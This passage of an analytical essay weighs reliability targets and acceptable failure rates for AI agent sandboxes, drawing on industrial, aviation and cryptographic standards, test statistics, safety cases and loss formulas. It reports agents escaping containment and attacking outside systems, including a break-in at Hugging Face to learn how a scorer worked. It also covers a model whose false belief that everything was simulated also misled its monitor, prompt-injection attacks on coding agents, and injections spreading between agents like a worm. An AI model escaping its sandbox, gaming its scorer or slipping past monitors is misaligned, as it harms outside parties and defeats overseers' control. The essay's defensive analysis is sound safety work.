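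Extra layers also block more legitimate work, because it has to pass all of them. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of harmless commands for different reasons, together they block about 3%. Littlewood and Strigini list false alarms, running costs and delays among the reasons a company can't keep adding detectors.

The objection is therefore strongest against complicated custom layers that resemble the existing ones. Anthropic's custom allowlist proxy failed, and the company advises others to be wary of custom components. Standard components can also have undiscovered flaws, as Dinaburg's agent showed, and when thousands of companies run the same code, one flaw can affect them all. An operator who needs another layer can often add one without writing new code, by removing a credential, closing a network route or taking an entry off the allowlist.

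## What reliability targets exist, and can containment be shown to meet one?

An operator who keeps adding layers of containment needs a way to decide when there are enough. Engineers who build factories, airliners and ciphers work to numerical targets, but each target is defined for a different kind of quantity, and none quite fits a sandbox for an AI agent.

### Failures per demand and per hour

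IEC 61508, the standard that includes the beta-factor model, covers electronic systems that prevent accidents, such as one that shuts a valve when a boiler overheats. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with one target range for systems that have to act at most once a year and another for systems that act more often or continuously.

| Level | Chance of dangerous failure per demand (at most one demand a year) | Chance of dangerous failure per hour (more frequent or continuous use) |
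|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

A control that works 99% of the time falls on the line between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the middle column, which assumes at most one demand a year. If the coding agent issued one harmful command a year and its filter missed 1% of them, one would get through about once a century. At 1,000 harmful commands a day, the same filter would let through ten a day. A SIL for an agent's control therefore means little unless the operator also knows how often the control will be needed.

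Aviation regulators want any failure that would probably destroy the aircraft to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour. According to European guidance, this target is based on past accident rates. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to the aircraft's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind and allotted each a hundredth of that total.

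An agent's operator could divide up a total in the same way, but would first need a list of the ways the agent could get out, and the agent in Dinaburg's test found some that nobody had listed. European rules also forbid any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure. OpenAI's package mirror would have broken a rule like this, because a single flaw in it let agents reach the internet.

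Neither field assigns software its own failure rate. The calculations in IEC 61508 cover random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. For design mistakes, the standard lists methods that developers should use at each level. DO-178C, the main guidance on aircraft software, also demands stricter development and checking as the consequences of failure get worse, because it treats the available ways of estimating software error rates as untrustworthy. Sandboxes mostly fail through design and configuration mistakes, so the closest precedent from these fields is a list of development and checking methods.

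Cryptographers measure a cipher's security by how much work it would take to break. A cipher has 128-bit security if the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations, or 3.4 × 10^38. A machine that did a billion billion operations a second would need about 11 trillion years. Confidence in this figure comes from decades in which specialists have looked for shortcuts and published what they found, because nobody has tested it by running the attack. In 2011, researchers found a way to recover an AES key in about 2^126 operations, which cut the work to roughly a quarter but made no practical difference.

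There is no comparable figure for a sandbox. Dinaburg's agent took about 12 hours to escape the most up-to-date QEMU virtual machine he built. His test gives only an upper bound on the time needed to escape, because another agent might find a quicker way.

### Levels that name the attacker

Security specialists often grade a system by the attackers it should stop. The best-known example in AI is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research organisation RAND on protecting the numbers a model learns in training. It defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attack.

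| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Rough resources behind the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the leading hacking institutions, mostly states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
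| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

This is close to the budgeted failure rate that cryptographers use, except that it states the attacker's budget and leaves the failure rate vague. A level-3 system should probably stop most attacks of its class, but RAND doesn't give a number of break-ins per year. Industrial engineers also use separate scales for accidents and security. They use IEC 61508's failure rates for accidents, while IEC 62443, the standard for securing industrial control systems, has four levels that range from careless misuse to attackers with extensive resources.

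A contained agent is hard to place on RAND's scale, because RAND assumed that more skill takes more people and money. Twelve hours of work belongs in the top row of the table, with amateurs, but amateurs don't normally find three unknown flaws in virtual-machine software. RAND was also concerned with people trying to get in and steal something, whereas an agent starts inside, often with a shell, and its operator may run thousands of copies.

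Because levels are graded by attacker, a system can also lose its level without changing. If anyone with $1,000 can rent an agent with the skills of a criminal group, a level-1 attacker becomes a level-3 attacker, and the operator has to rebuild the defence to keep the same level.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a team runs an agent n times and it never escapes. The true failure rate p could still be above zero, since a clean record has a probability of (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

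(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 500 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.6%. Supporting a claim of less than one failure in a million runs takes about three million clean runs, or about 4.7 million runs in total if one fails. These figures assume that the runs are independent, that they resemble the runs the claim is about, and that somebody would notice an escape. If reviewers catch only half of all escapes, the team needs twice as many runs.

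For aviation's target, the rule requires three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, did this kind of calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) and concluded that nobody can measure software reliability at that level. They also rejected two shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate, but at these levels the extrapolation needs an impractical amount of testing. The second is to combine several versions of modest reliability and multiply their failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and Knight and Leveson's experiment had already cast doubt on that. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

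Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They argued that someone with no prior opinion about a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000. To be confident after the same test that it will run for a million hours, that person would have to be almost that confident beforehand. Most of the confidence would then come from other evidence, such as careful development or a formal proof, and nobody knew how to turn such evidence into a failure rate as low as one in a billion.

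Agents are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because thousands can run at once. Many of the original SandboxEscapeBench runs cost about a dollar. At that price, three million would cost about $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. So enough tests could be run to support a claim of one in a million, which isn't true of aviation's target. But the result would apply only to one model in one version of the sandbox. Anthropic's Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 behaved very differently on the same test, so each would need its own three million runs.

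### When someone chooses the inputs

A test with no failures is evidence only about inputs like the ones tested. Suppose the coding agent could issue a trillion commands, and testers try three million at random without getting one past the filter. They can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one command in a million gets through. Nearly a million commands could still get through, and an attacker could use them.

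Testers use their time much better by trying attacks instead of random commands. The 3/n rule still doesn't apply to the next attacker, because that attacker's ideas aren't a random sample of the testers' ideas. A thousand variations on one team's favourite attack may show little more than a single attempt.

A good attack test therefore supports a claim about particular testers with a particular model and budget. Such a claim looks more like one of RAND's security levels than one of IEC 61508's safety integrity levels.

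### One failure in 47,002 runs

One published figure looks like a measured failure rate for containment. Live in the Future's *141,006 Test Sessions. 3 Escaped Agents* (2026) calls one in 47,002 the first empirical rate of its kind. The rate is Anthropic's three break-ins divided by the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed. Anthropic confirms both numbers in its own report, but says the three incidents involved six runs. The table shows how the rate changes when we count differently.

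| Count | Out of | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,002 | 1 in 228,000 to 1 in 16,000 |
| 6 runs | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,501 | 1 in 64,000 to 1 in 11,000 |
| 7 runs | About 481 million transcripts | 1 in 69 million | 1 in 171 million to 1 in 33 million |

The last row comes from a later search. In August, Anthropic discovered that its first review had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, and these contained a fourth incident. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January 2026, three months before the earliest case the company had known about. The new run can't simply be added to the other six, because it wasn't among the 141,006. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many that had nothing to do with hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access,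 and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

So nearly the same set of events gives one failure in 23,501 or one in 69 million, depending on the denominator. BTW Media warns that the 141,006 runs varied in model, benchmark, configuration and date, and that a percentage calculated from them would have false precision. The intervals in the table are also too narrow because they assume independent runs, whereas four of the seven runs involved attacks on the same company in the same scenario, and one contractor had built all the environments. The runs also lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so a run here is very different from a session in which an agent answers an email.

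With no boundary in place, each of these rates combines two separate chances:

chance of an incident = chance that the internet is open × chance that the agent then attacks something real

The first depends on the people who set up the environment. To study the second, Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation. In a hacking exercise based on the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%. The rate of one in 47,002 therefore wouldn't be accurate for an operator with a properly closed network, who would see no incidents by this route, or for one who repeated the contractor's mistake and gave Mythos 5 the same kind of task, who might see them in most runs.

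Live in the Future nevertheless applies the rate to a business world with 100,000 agent sessions a day and estimates 777 escapes a year, at a cost of $3.8 billion. It acknowledges that the tests involved hacking without the usual safeguards, and that a rate 100 times lower would mean about eight escapes a year. But the factor of 100 is also a guess, because nobody has measured the rate for ordinary work.

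Anthropic's further experiments also show that a single good run proves little. The company was somewhat reassured when one research model stopped attacking after realising its target was real. But when researchers restarted that run from earlier points, the model kept attacking in most of the new runs, so the original outcome may have been luck.

### Forecasting failures that are too rare to see

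If millions of runs are impractical, a developer could try to predict rare failures from a small test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this using how likely a model was to misbehave, whereas ordinary testing records only whether it did. A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, so researchers can calculate the chance of a particular harmful reply without waiting for the model to produce it, even if that chance is one in a trillion.

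The researchers then look at the most dangerous prompts in the test and at how the worst one changes as the test grows. Here they borrow from extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a thousand years from a few decades of records. Let p_n be the failure chance of the worst prompt among n. The forecast assumes that p_n roughly follows this pattern:

−log p_n ≈ C × n^(−a)

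C and a are constants that the researchers estimate from the test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails with probability 10^-12 and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10^-8. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 12 to 8. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will fail about once in 215,000 tries, the worst of 100,000 about once in 3,600, and the worst of a million about once in 234. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no failures, but could still predict that the next million would include a prompt this bad.

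Jones and colleagues tried this on behaviours such as giving dangerous chemical instructions and choosing actions that gain power. They report that the method can forecast risks for up to about 1,000 times as many prompts as they tested. If its assumptions hold, a few thousand runs would be enough instead of three million.

The test prompts have to come from the same distribution as the prompts in real use, so the forecast doesn't cover an attacker who writes unusual ones. The pattern also has to continue beyond the data, and the researchers have to specify the harmful output in advance. This last condition is hard to meet for an agent, because its escape may take hundreds of steps, with results from real software in between, and nobody can get the probability of the whole sequence directly from the model. Researchers could still apply the method to a single decision, such as whether the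 agent runs a forbidden command.

The method is also much better suited to a model's behaviour than to a sandbox. With the filter that fails on exactly one command in a million, every other command has a failure chance of zero, so a small test would almost certainly contain only zeros, with no trend to extrapolate.

### Safety cases and the 30-minute rule

When engineers in some industries can't measure a failure rate, they have to argue that the system is safe instead. The UK's nuclear industry formally introduced such arguments, called safety cases, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, though they admitted that it wasn't yet clear what such a case would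 look like.

The claim in a safety case might be that the coding agent can't send the customer database to a stranger. The supporting argument could be that neither the database nor any password for it is in the sandbox, and that traffic can leave only through a proxy that downloads approved packages. Each step needs its own evidence, such as a search for passwords, a connection test before every run and an audit of the proxy. Unlike an overall score of 99.9%, this breakdown lets a reviewer challenge the weakest step, perhaps by asking what else on the company's network the agent can reach.

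OpenAI made its own proposal in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, shortly after it had paused training because an agent slipped through its internet restrictions. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that nobody predicted.

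The documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. For containment, The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model still in training, and keep records that agents can't alter. 卜 (Bu) of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that another member of staff must write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and separately estimates the risk. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. OpenAI should have a plan ready to pause every run that depends on the case if someone discovers a problem that undermines it, such as a new software flaw.

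The firmest numbers in OpenAI's rules are response times. Its 30-minute rule is older than the proposal and appears in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to clear a serious alert before a pause. The September guidelines add an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a system that blocks further output from the model within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

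If everyone uses all the time allowed, an agent could continue for about an hour after monitoring flags it. That would have been fast enough in July if OpenAI's simulation of the incident is right. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the upgraded monitoring could have raised an alert more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. But Mythos 5's harmful package was online for only about an hour, and 15 systems ran it in that time. OpenAI has sometimes responded much faster than its limits require. In the September incident, according to The Tribune, monitoring flagged the agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. These figures all come from OpenAI.

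Response time is also counted only from when the monitoring detects something. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning on the transcripts of its three main incidents. They would have caught two but missed the Mythos 5 case, because the monitor followed the model's reasoning and also concluded that everything was simulated. A safety case that relies on monitoring therefore needs evidence about the miss rate, particularly for agents that have reasoned their way to a false conclusion. Good monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its own adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors.

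Before OpenAI's proposal, Feakins and colleagues had criticised how AI developers use safety cases, which were developed in their own discipline, safety assurance. They object that developers typically argue an AI model is safe to release because tests on the finished model found nothing wrong. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, and the tests are only part of the evidence. They also criticise researchers for splitting the argument into separate cases for separate stages, and for attaching test results to a claim without explaining why those results support it. The field uses the term "paper safety" for a badly done safety case that serves only to approve a decision someone has already made.

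OpenAI's proposal addresses some of this. It applies while a model is still in training, and it gives someone the job of disagreeing, through the dissenting report. But the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning and left out deployment, the kind of division Feakins and colleagues warned about. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety reviews at every stage from research to public release. Raj reports that by then every OpenAI research job that ran agents also needed an approved safety case. Control Room can refuse to run a job without authorisation, but software can't assess whether the argument behind the approval is sound.

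Westover (2026) raises a more basic objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He expects reviewers to make unprincipled judgements while companies press them to say yes, so that dangerous work continues "with a stamp of approval". He is writing about a scheme in which outside auditors could halt a company's development, but OpenAI's internal vetoes seem more exposed to this pressure because the people who hold them work for the company.

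Westover's point is strongest for claims about a model's goals or choices. Containment is easier to argue about because reviewers can check, for example, whether a password is in the sandbox or whether a package mirror has its own route to the internet. A competent reviewer might well have asked about these before July. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, isn't sure OpenAI's plan would be enough, but thinks it would be a huge improvement if the company really carried it out.

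### Official standards and sandbox scores

No standards body appears to have set a maximum failure rate for agent containment by December 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, asks developers of the most capable models to decide for themselves which risks they will accept and to name the attackers their security is meant to stop. It therefore grades security by attacker, as RAND does. In the US, the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from the standards institute NIST leaves each organisation to choose its own tolerance for risk. In January 2026, NIST was still at the stage of asking for public comments on the security of agents.

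Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. It could agree on a target faster than a government would, though its founders would have to meet that target themselves. Westover thinks even a standard for what a safety case should contain would be hard to write, because the cases will be complicated and reviewers will have no settled principles for judging them.

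Some people have proposed scores for sandboxes instead. The 0-to-4 scale of enforcement strength in TechRadar's opinion piece grades how hard a limit is to bypass or switch off. That is useful to ask a supplier about, but the score doesn't measure whether the limit is the right one. Claude Cowork's first egress filter could have scored well and would still have let a user's documents out. The piece's author runs Coder, which sells environments where programmers and coding agents work, so his company could benefit if buyers start to judge products this way.

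SandboxEscapeBench comes from AISI, a government body that doesn't sell sandboxes, but it scores models on flaws its designers planted. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's count of reachable operating-system features does compare products, but a low count doesn't rule out flaws, as Firecracker's record showed.

Live in the Future proposes that every leading developer publish its containment failure rate each quarter, and that agents with network access pass a containment test before release. Publishing would produce more data than one company's review, but developers would choose what counts as a run or a failure, and Anthropic's figures show how much those choices can change the rate. Once developers know what is in a compulsory test, they can fix the particular flaws it checks for and train their models on the particular temptations it uses, so testers would need new attacks for every release.

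## What failure rate is acceptable for containing an AI agent?

There is no official target, so each company that runs agents has to decide what rate of containment failure to accept. Its advisers will probably disagree about both the number and how to choose it. Some won't accept any failure rate above zero for a known flaw, while others would compare the expected damage with the value of the agent's work. Many alignment researchers, who study how to give models the goals their developers intend, doubt that any sandbox will contain a sufficiently capable agent.

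### Closing every known hole

Willison has said for years that 99% is a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the other 1%. Willison (2026) discusses a case involving Cortex, an agent made by the data company Snowflake. Cortex could run certain commands without asking the user, including one that normally just displays a file. An attacker hid instructions in a project's documentation, and the agent ran a command that looked like the permitted one but also downloaded and started malicious software. Willison doesn't trust any list of safe commands. He would rather assume that an agent's commands can do anything the operating system allows, and set the limits in the operating system.

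In August 2026 he made the same argument about Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves commands. The security researcher Johann Rehberger claims that his attack on it works 80% of the time. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but the classifier, which had let the program start, blocked the command to end it. The agent ran a malicious file without realising it and didn't obey hidden instructions, so even a perfect score on a prompt-injection benchmark wouldn't have ruled the attack out.

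The case for requiring a failure rate of zero is strongest when a complete fix exists, as it does for SQL injection. If a patch stopped 99.99% of attempts, a program that made one attempt a second would get through in about three hours on average. Programmers would rightly call that a vulnerability, because parameterised queries prevent the attack entirely and take almost no extra work.

Critics reply that no whole system meets this standard. The sandboxes that Willison prefers have flaws too. In October 2026 he described a flaw in the restricted frame that ChatGPT uses to display small web apps. Researchers at Parameter Labs had found a way out of the frame that could expose a signed-in user's private data if the user opened a shared link. OpenAI was able to fix the flaw once it knew about it. The demand for zero failures applies to flaws that someone has found and can fix, so an undiscovered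 flaw doesn't refute it.

The critics' other point is harder to answer. An agent that can't affect anything outside its sandbox can't do much work, so somebody has to decide which openings are worth allowing. The rule about known holes doesn't help with that decision. It also gives no guidance on weaknesses that have no complete fix, such as prompt injection, beyond not relying on the model to resist them.

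Security teams often combine a few fixed requirements with judgement about the rest. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* calls three controls mandatory: limits on network traffic, a block on writing files outside the workspace, and a block on changing configuration files anywhere. The last one matters because other programs may read those files and act on them outside the sandbox. Yet NVIDIA tells readers to fit all its controls to their use case and risk tolerance, so they can still decide how much failure to accept, even for the mandatory controls.

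### Security as risk management

Lampson asked in 1973 how to confine a program completely, but he was more practical in *Computer Security in the Real World* (2004). He argued that people balance the cost of protection against the risk of loss when they buy security, and that they often buy little because it is expensive to set up and a nuisance to use. A house lock, for example, doesn't keep out every burglar, but it works together with the police, who make burglary a poor way to earn a living. It also mustn't inconvenience the residents too much. Sandhu similarly thought, in *Good-Enough Security* (2003), that good enough is better than perfect, but that working out what counts as good enough is the hard part.

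Anthropic applies this reasoning to agents by dividing the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. A year earlier, it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. It now gives that access routinely and says this has made its developers more productive. As agents do more of the work that used to need a person or a team, not deploying them means giving up more, so Anthropic tries to limit the potential damage instead of refusing access. For example, it considers agents with read-only database access suitable for far wider use than agents that can change a live database.

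This approach doesn't always lead to deployment. In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because it judged the potential damage too great, though it expects to release similarly capable models more widely once defenders have strengthened critical systems. That is a reasonable way to decide, and a rule that demanded perfection would not have allowed either choice.

Anthropic says that better training and safeguards have reduced the chance of failure, while wider access has increased the possible damage. Risk is the chance of failure times the damage, so if the chance halves and the damage triples, the risk rises by half. The chance is harder to estimate than the damage. A company can usually list what an agent has access to, but it has much less idea how often the agent will misuse that access, and a new model can suddenly change that rate.

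A company can also overlook failures that have already happened. When Anthropic published this account in May, its models had already broken into outside systems during tests, and nobody at the company knew. An estimate of the failure rate based on its incident records would have been too low.

Experts can be wrong in the same direction. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens recalls that in 2025, a year before agents broke out at OpenAI, some people dismissed his group's work on sandbox escapes as protection against a science-fiction scenario.

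### When nobody can refute a requirement

Risk managers, in turn, object that the claim that a particular control is necessary can't be refuted. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Herley points out that a break-in shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure. Suppose a consultant says that an agent must run in a virtual machine to be secure. To refute this, we would need an agent that is secure without one. If an agent has run for five years in an ordinary container with no break-in, the consultant can reply that it has been lucky. A single escape, however, refutes the claim that a control is sufficient.

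Herley concludes that security advice tends to accumulate because people always have a reason to add a requirement but never have proof that an old one is unnecessary. His argument applies to NVIDIA's mandatory list and to Willison's view that a sandbox is the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker.

It shows that "secure" is too vague a goal to test a requirement against, not that either of them is wrong. A narrower goal solves much of the problem. If someone claims that only a network limit would have prevented the theft in Anthropic's phishing exercise, we can repeat the same attack without the network limit and see whether another control stops it. If one does, the claim is wrong. Tying a requirement to a named attack also gives the company a reason to drop the requirement when that attack stops mattering.

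### Two agents with the same loss budget

If likelihood and damage can both be estimated, a company can calculate the failure rate it can bear:

expected yearly loss = runs per year × failure rate × average loss per failure

acceptable failure rate = yearly loss budget / (runs per year × average loss per failure)

Suppose a company runs each of two agents 100,000 times a year and will accept an average loss of $10,000 a year from each. The first agent edits a disposable copy of a project. If it ruins the copy, someone spends a few minutes starting again, which costs $10. The second agent pays suppliers, and a wrong payment costs $50,000. The third column of figures shows what happens if the bank limits the payment agent to $500 per run.

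| | Edits a copy | Moves money | Moves money, $500 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss per failure | $10 | $50,000 | $500 |
| Failure rate it can bear | 1 in 100 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Average failures per year | 1,000 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Clean test runs needed to support that rate | 300 | 1.5 million | 15,000 |

A control that works 99% of the time is good enough for the first agent, but for the second it would let through 1,000 wrong payments a year, totaling $50 million.

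The last row uses the rule that n runs without a failure support a failure rate of about 3/n. At 100,000 runs a year, the company would need 15 years of payments without a failure to support its target rate, but with the $500 limit it would need only about eight weeks. The limit helps more than the formula alone suggests, because it also lets the company find out whether it has met its target.

The $10 figure for the first agent holds only if the agent can't reach anything except the copy, a condition the table leaves out. If an escape from the sandbox would cost $1 million, the company could tolerate an escape in only one of every ten million runs, even if it allotted its whole budget to escapes. So the company can let the agent spoil one copy in a hundred, but it needs an extremely reliable sandbox around the copies. If the sandbox were only 99% reliable, the company would expect 1,000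 escapes a year.

The formula also shows when to stop buying protection. Suppose the payment agent, without the limit, makes one wrong payment in 100,000 runs, which costs $50,000 a year on average. A control that costs $30,000 a year and cuts the rate to one in 500,000 saves $40,000 a year, so it is worth buying. If a second control, also costing $30,000 a year, would cut the remaining loss from $10,000 to $2,000, it isn't worth buying because it saves only $8,000. Someone following Lampson or Sandhu would therefore buy only the first control, while someone who insists on zero failures would buy both.

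### Where the calculation breaks down

A frequent small loss and a rare enormous one can have the same average. A one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing $10 million also averages $10,000 a year. That loss would bankrupt a company with $2 million in the bank, so it wouldn't have the other 999 years to recover the money. Insurance can turn this risk into a regular cost if the harm is financial, but it can't restore the privacy of people whose medical records an agent has published.

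The average loss may be unknowable if losses have no clear upper limit. Suppose one in 10,000 of the payment agent's failures spreads through the banking system and costs $1 billion. This adds $100,000 to the average loss per failure, tripling it to about $150,000, and the acceptable failure rate falls to one in 1.5 million. But a company that had studied 100 past failures would have only a 1% chance of having seen such a case. Without one, it would calculate the lower average and have no reason to doubt it.

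Some patterns of loss have no finite average. Engineers often describe very uneven losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^α, where m is the smallest loss and a lower α means more extreme losses. The average is α × m / (α − 1) if α is above 1, and infinite otherwise. With m at $1,000, the average is $2,000 when α is 2, $11,000 when α is 1.1 and $101,000 when α is 1.01. A company is unlikely to have enough data to tell an α of 1.1 from one of 1.01, yet the acceptable failure rates for the two differ by a factor of about nine. Real losses are limited by how much there is to destroy, but that is little help if the limit is a power grid or a stock market, the examples Mickens gives in the Harvard Gazette interview.

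The calculation also depends on whose losses count. If suppliers or customers bear $40,000 of each $50,000 loss, and the company doesn't have to compensate them, it counts only $10,000 per failure. The first control in the example then saves the company $8,000 a year, so it no longer seems worth $30,000, although it still prevents $40,000 in total losses. American courts often assess negligence with the Learned Hand formula, under which a company is at fault if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. If everyone's losses are included, a company that refused the control would be negligent under this formula. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI tested its agents, so OpenAI's own risk tolerance couldn't justify the risk to Hugging Face.

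Finally, the failure rate depends on the amount at stake, because larger payoffs attract more attacks. Suppose each attempt to trick the payment agent costs a thief $1 and works one time in 1,000. With the $500 limit, an attempt brings in 50 cents on average, so the thief would lose money. If the company raises the limit to $5,000, an attempt brings in $5 on average. Each failure would then cost the company ten times as much, and thieves would have a reason to attack that they didn't have before. A thief who made 10,000 attempts a year would succeed about ten times, adding about $50,000 to the company's annual losses.

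This kind of deterrence is a large part of Lampson's case for imperfect locks. It works much less well on an agent that misbehaves to finish its task. Such an agent doesn't pay for its attempts, isn't deterred by prison, and may attack something with no resale value. METR concluded that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how a scorer worked. A company can't assume a system is safe from agents just because it contains nothing worth stealing.

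### An agent that doesn't try to leave

Alignment researchers have long doubted that safety can rest mainly on boxing, which means limiting what an AI can do. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* explains that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, would have too many sophisticated strategies for its makers to block them all. It quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's prediction that "sooner or later, it will out."

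The essay adds that oversight is scarce, so even reviewers who could recognise every dangerous action might not be able to check enough of the agent's actions. If they review a random 1% of them and the agent needs three bad actions to escape, they have about a 3% chance of seeing any of the three.

An earlier example assumed that agents try to get round their controls in one run in 10,000 and that the controls fail in 1% of those attempts, so one run in a million ends in a breach. These researchers expect that as agents improve, containment will fail almost every time an agent tries to escape. About one run in 10,000 would then end in an escape, and the only way to lower that rate would be to use a model that doesn't try.

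Many of them see the events of summer 2026 as support for this view. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post written a year after the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount how groups of agents debated, chose leaders and made sacrifices for one another while they cheated on their tasks. Their account is good evidence that training hadn't given the agents the goals OpenAI wanted. It is much weaker evidence that containment can't work, because the boundaries at OpenAI had ordinary faults. The security engineer Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison quotes, thinks a freely available model from 2025 could have done the same with the right software around it, and that the escape surprised only people who had assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were better. Nobody appears to have tested his claim, but if he is right, the escapes reveal more about the sandboxes than about the agents.

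In *deepy's Shortform*, the forum commenter deepy goes further and worries that better security could increase the risk to humanity. OpenAI had paused some of its work until it improved its security, and deepy's concern is that good sandboxes would let it continue before it knew how to align its models. This is a weak reason to leave a known vulnerability unfixed, because it assumes that the pause would otherwise last until alignment had improved and that no agent would do serious damage in the meantime. The underlying worry that a company may treat a repaired sandbox as evidence that its model is safe is more reasonable.

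The main reply to the alignment researchers is that alignment isn't ready either. *On the Loose* argues that even an agent without feelings or a sense of self may resist losing its money, computing power, credentials or copies, simply because it needs them to reach a long-term goal. But the essay calls alignment "no solution" because it is itself an unsolved problem, and points out that one company's success would affect only that company's agents. A well-meaning agent can also make a bad mistake or fall for a malicious instruction. It makes sense to require alignment in addition to a sandbox, but dropping the sandbox would mean replacing one unreliable control with another.

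### When each sandbox holds and the instructions spread

*Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) describes a danger that separate sandboxes don't address. OpenAI's alignment team has shown that a prompt injection can make a model pass the same injection on, though Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, hasn't seen this happen outside a test.

OpenAI's agents left instructions in a package store that changed what other agents did. Green compares the store with email, Slack and shared documents. Personal agents read and write messages all day, so a malicious instruction could spread between them like a computer worm. No agent would need to break out, because sending messages is part of its job.

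In a simple model of contagion between agents, a 1% failure rate is tolerable but a 3% rate may be disastrous. Suppose each hijacked agent sends the instruction that hijacked it to 50 others, and each of those has a 1% chance of obeying. Each hijacked agent then hijacks half an agent on average, so the outbreak dies out after reaching about two agents in total, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. If the chance is 3%, each hijacked agent hijacks 1.5 others on average, and the outbreak can keep growing until it runs out of agents.

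The threshold for the miss rate is one divided by the number of other agents each agent contacts. If agents start messaging 200 others instead of 50, the threshold falls from 2% to 0.5%, so a 1% miss rate is no longer safe even though the model and sandbox haven't changed. An operator can't find this threshold by testing one agent alone. Limiting how many others an agent can message would raise the threshold, and software can enforce that limit exactly, which it can't do for the miss rate.

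### Known precautions and unsolved control

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, April 2025) argues that people can and should keep AI under control as a tool, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. *AI is not normal technology* calls this view of control "deeply wrong", but agrees that some of the policy conclusions might be correct for other reasons.

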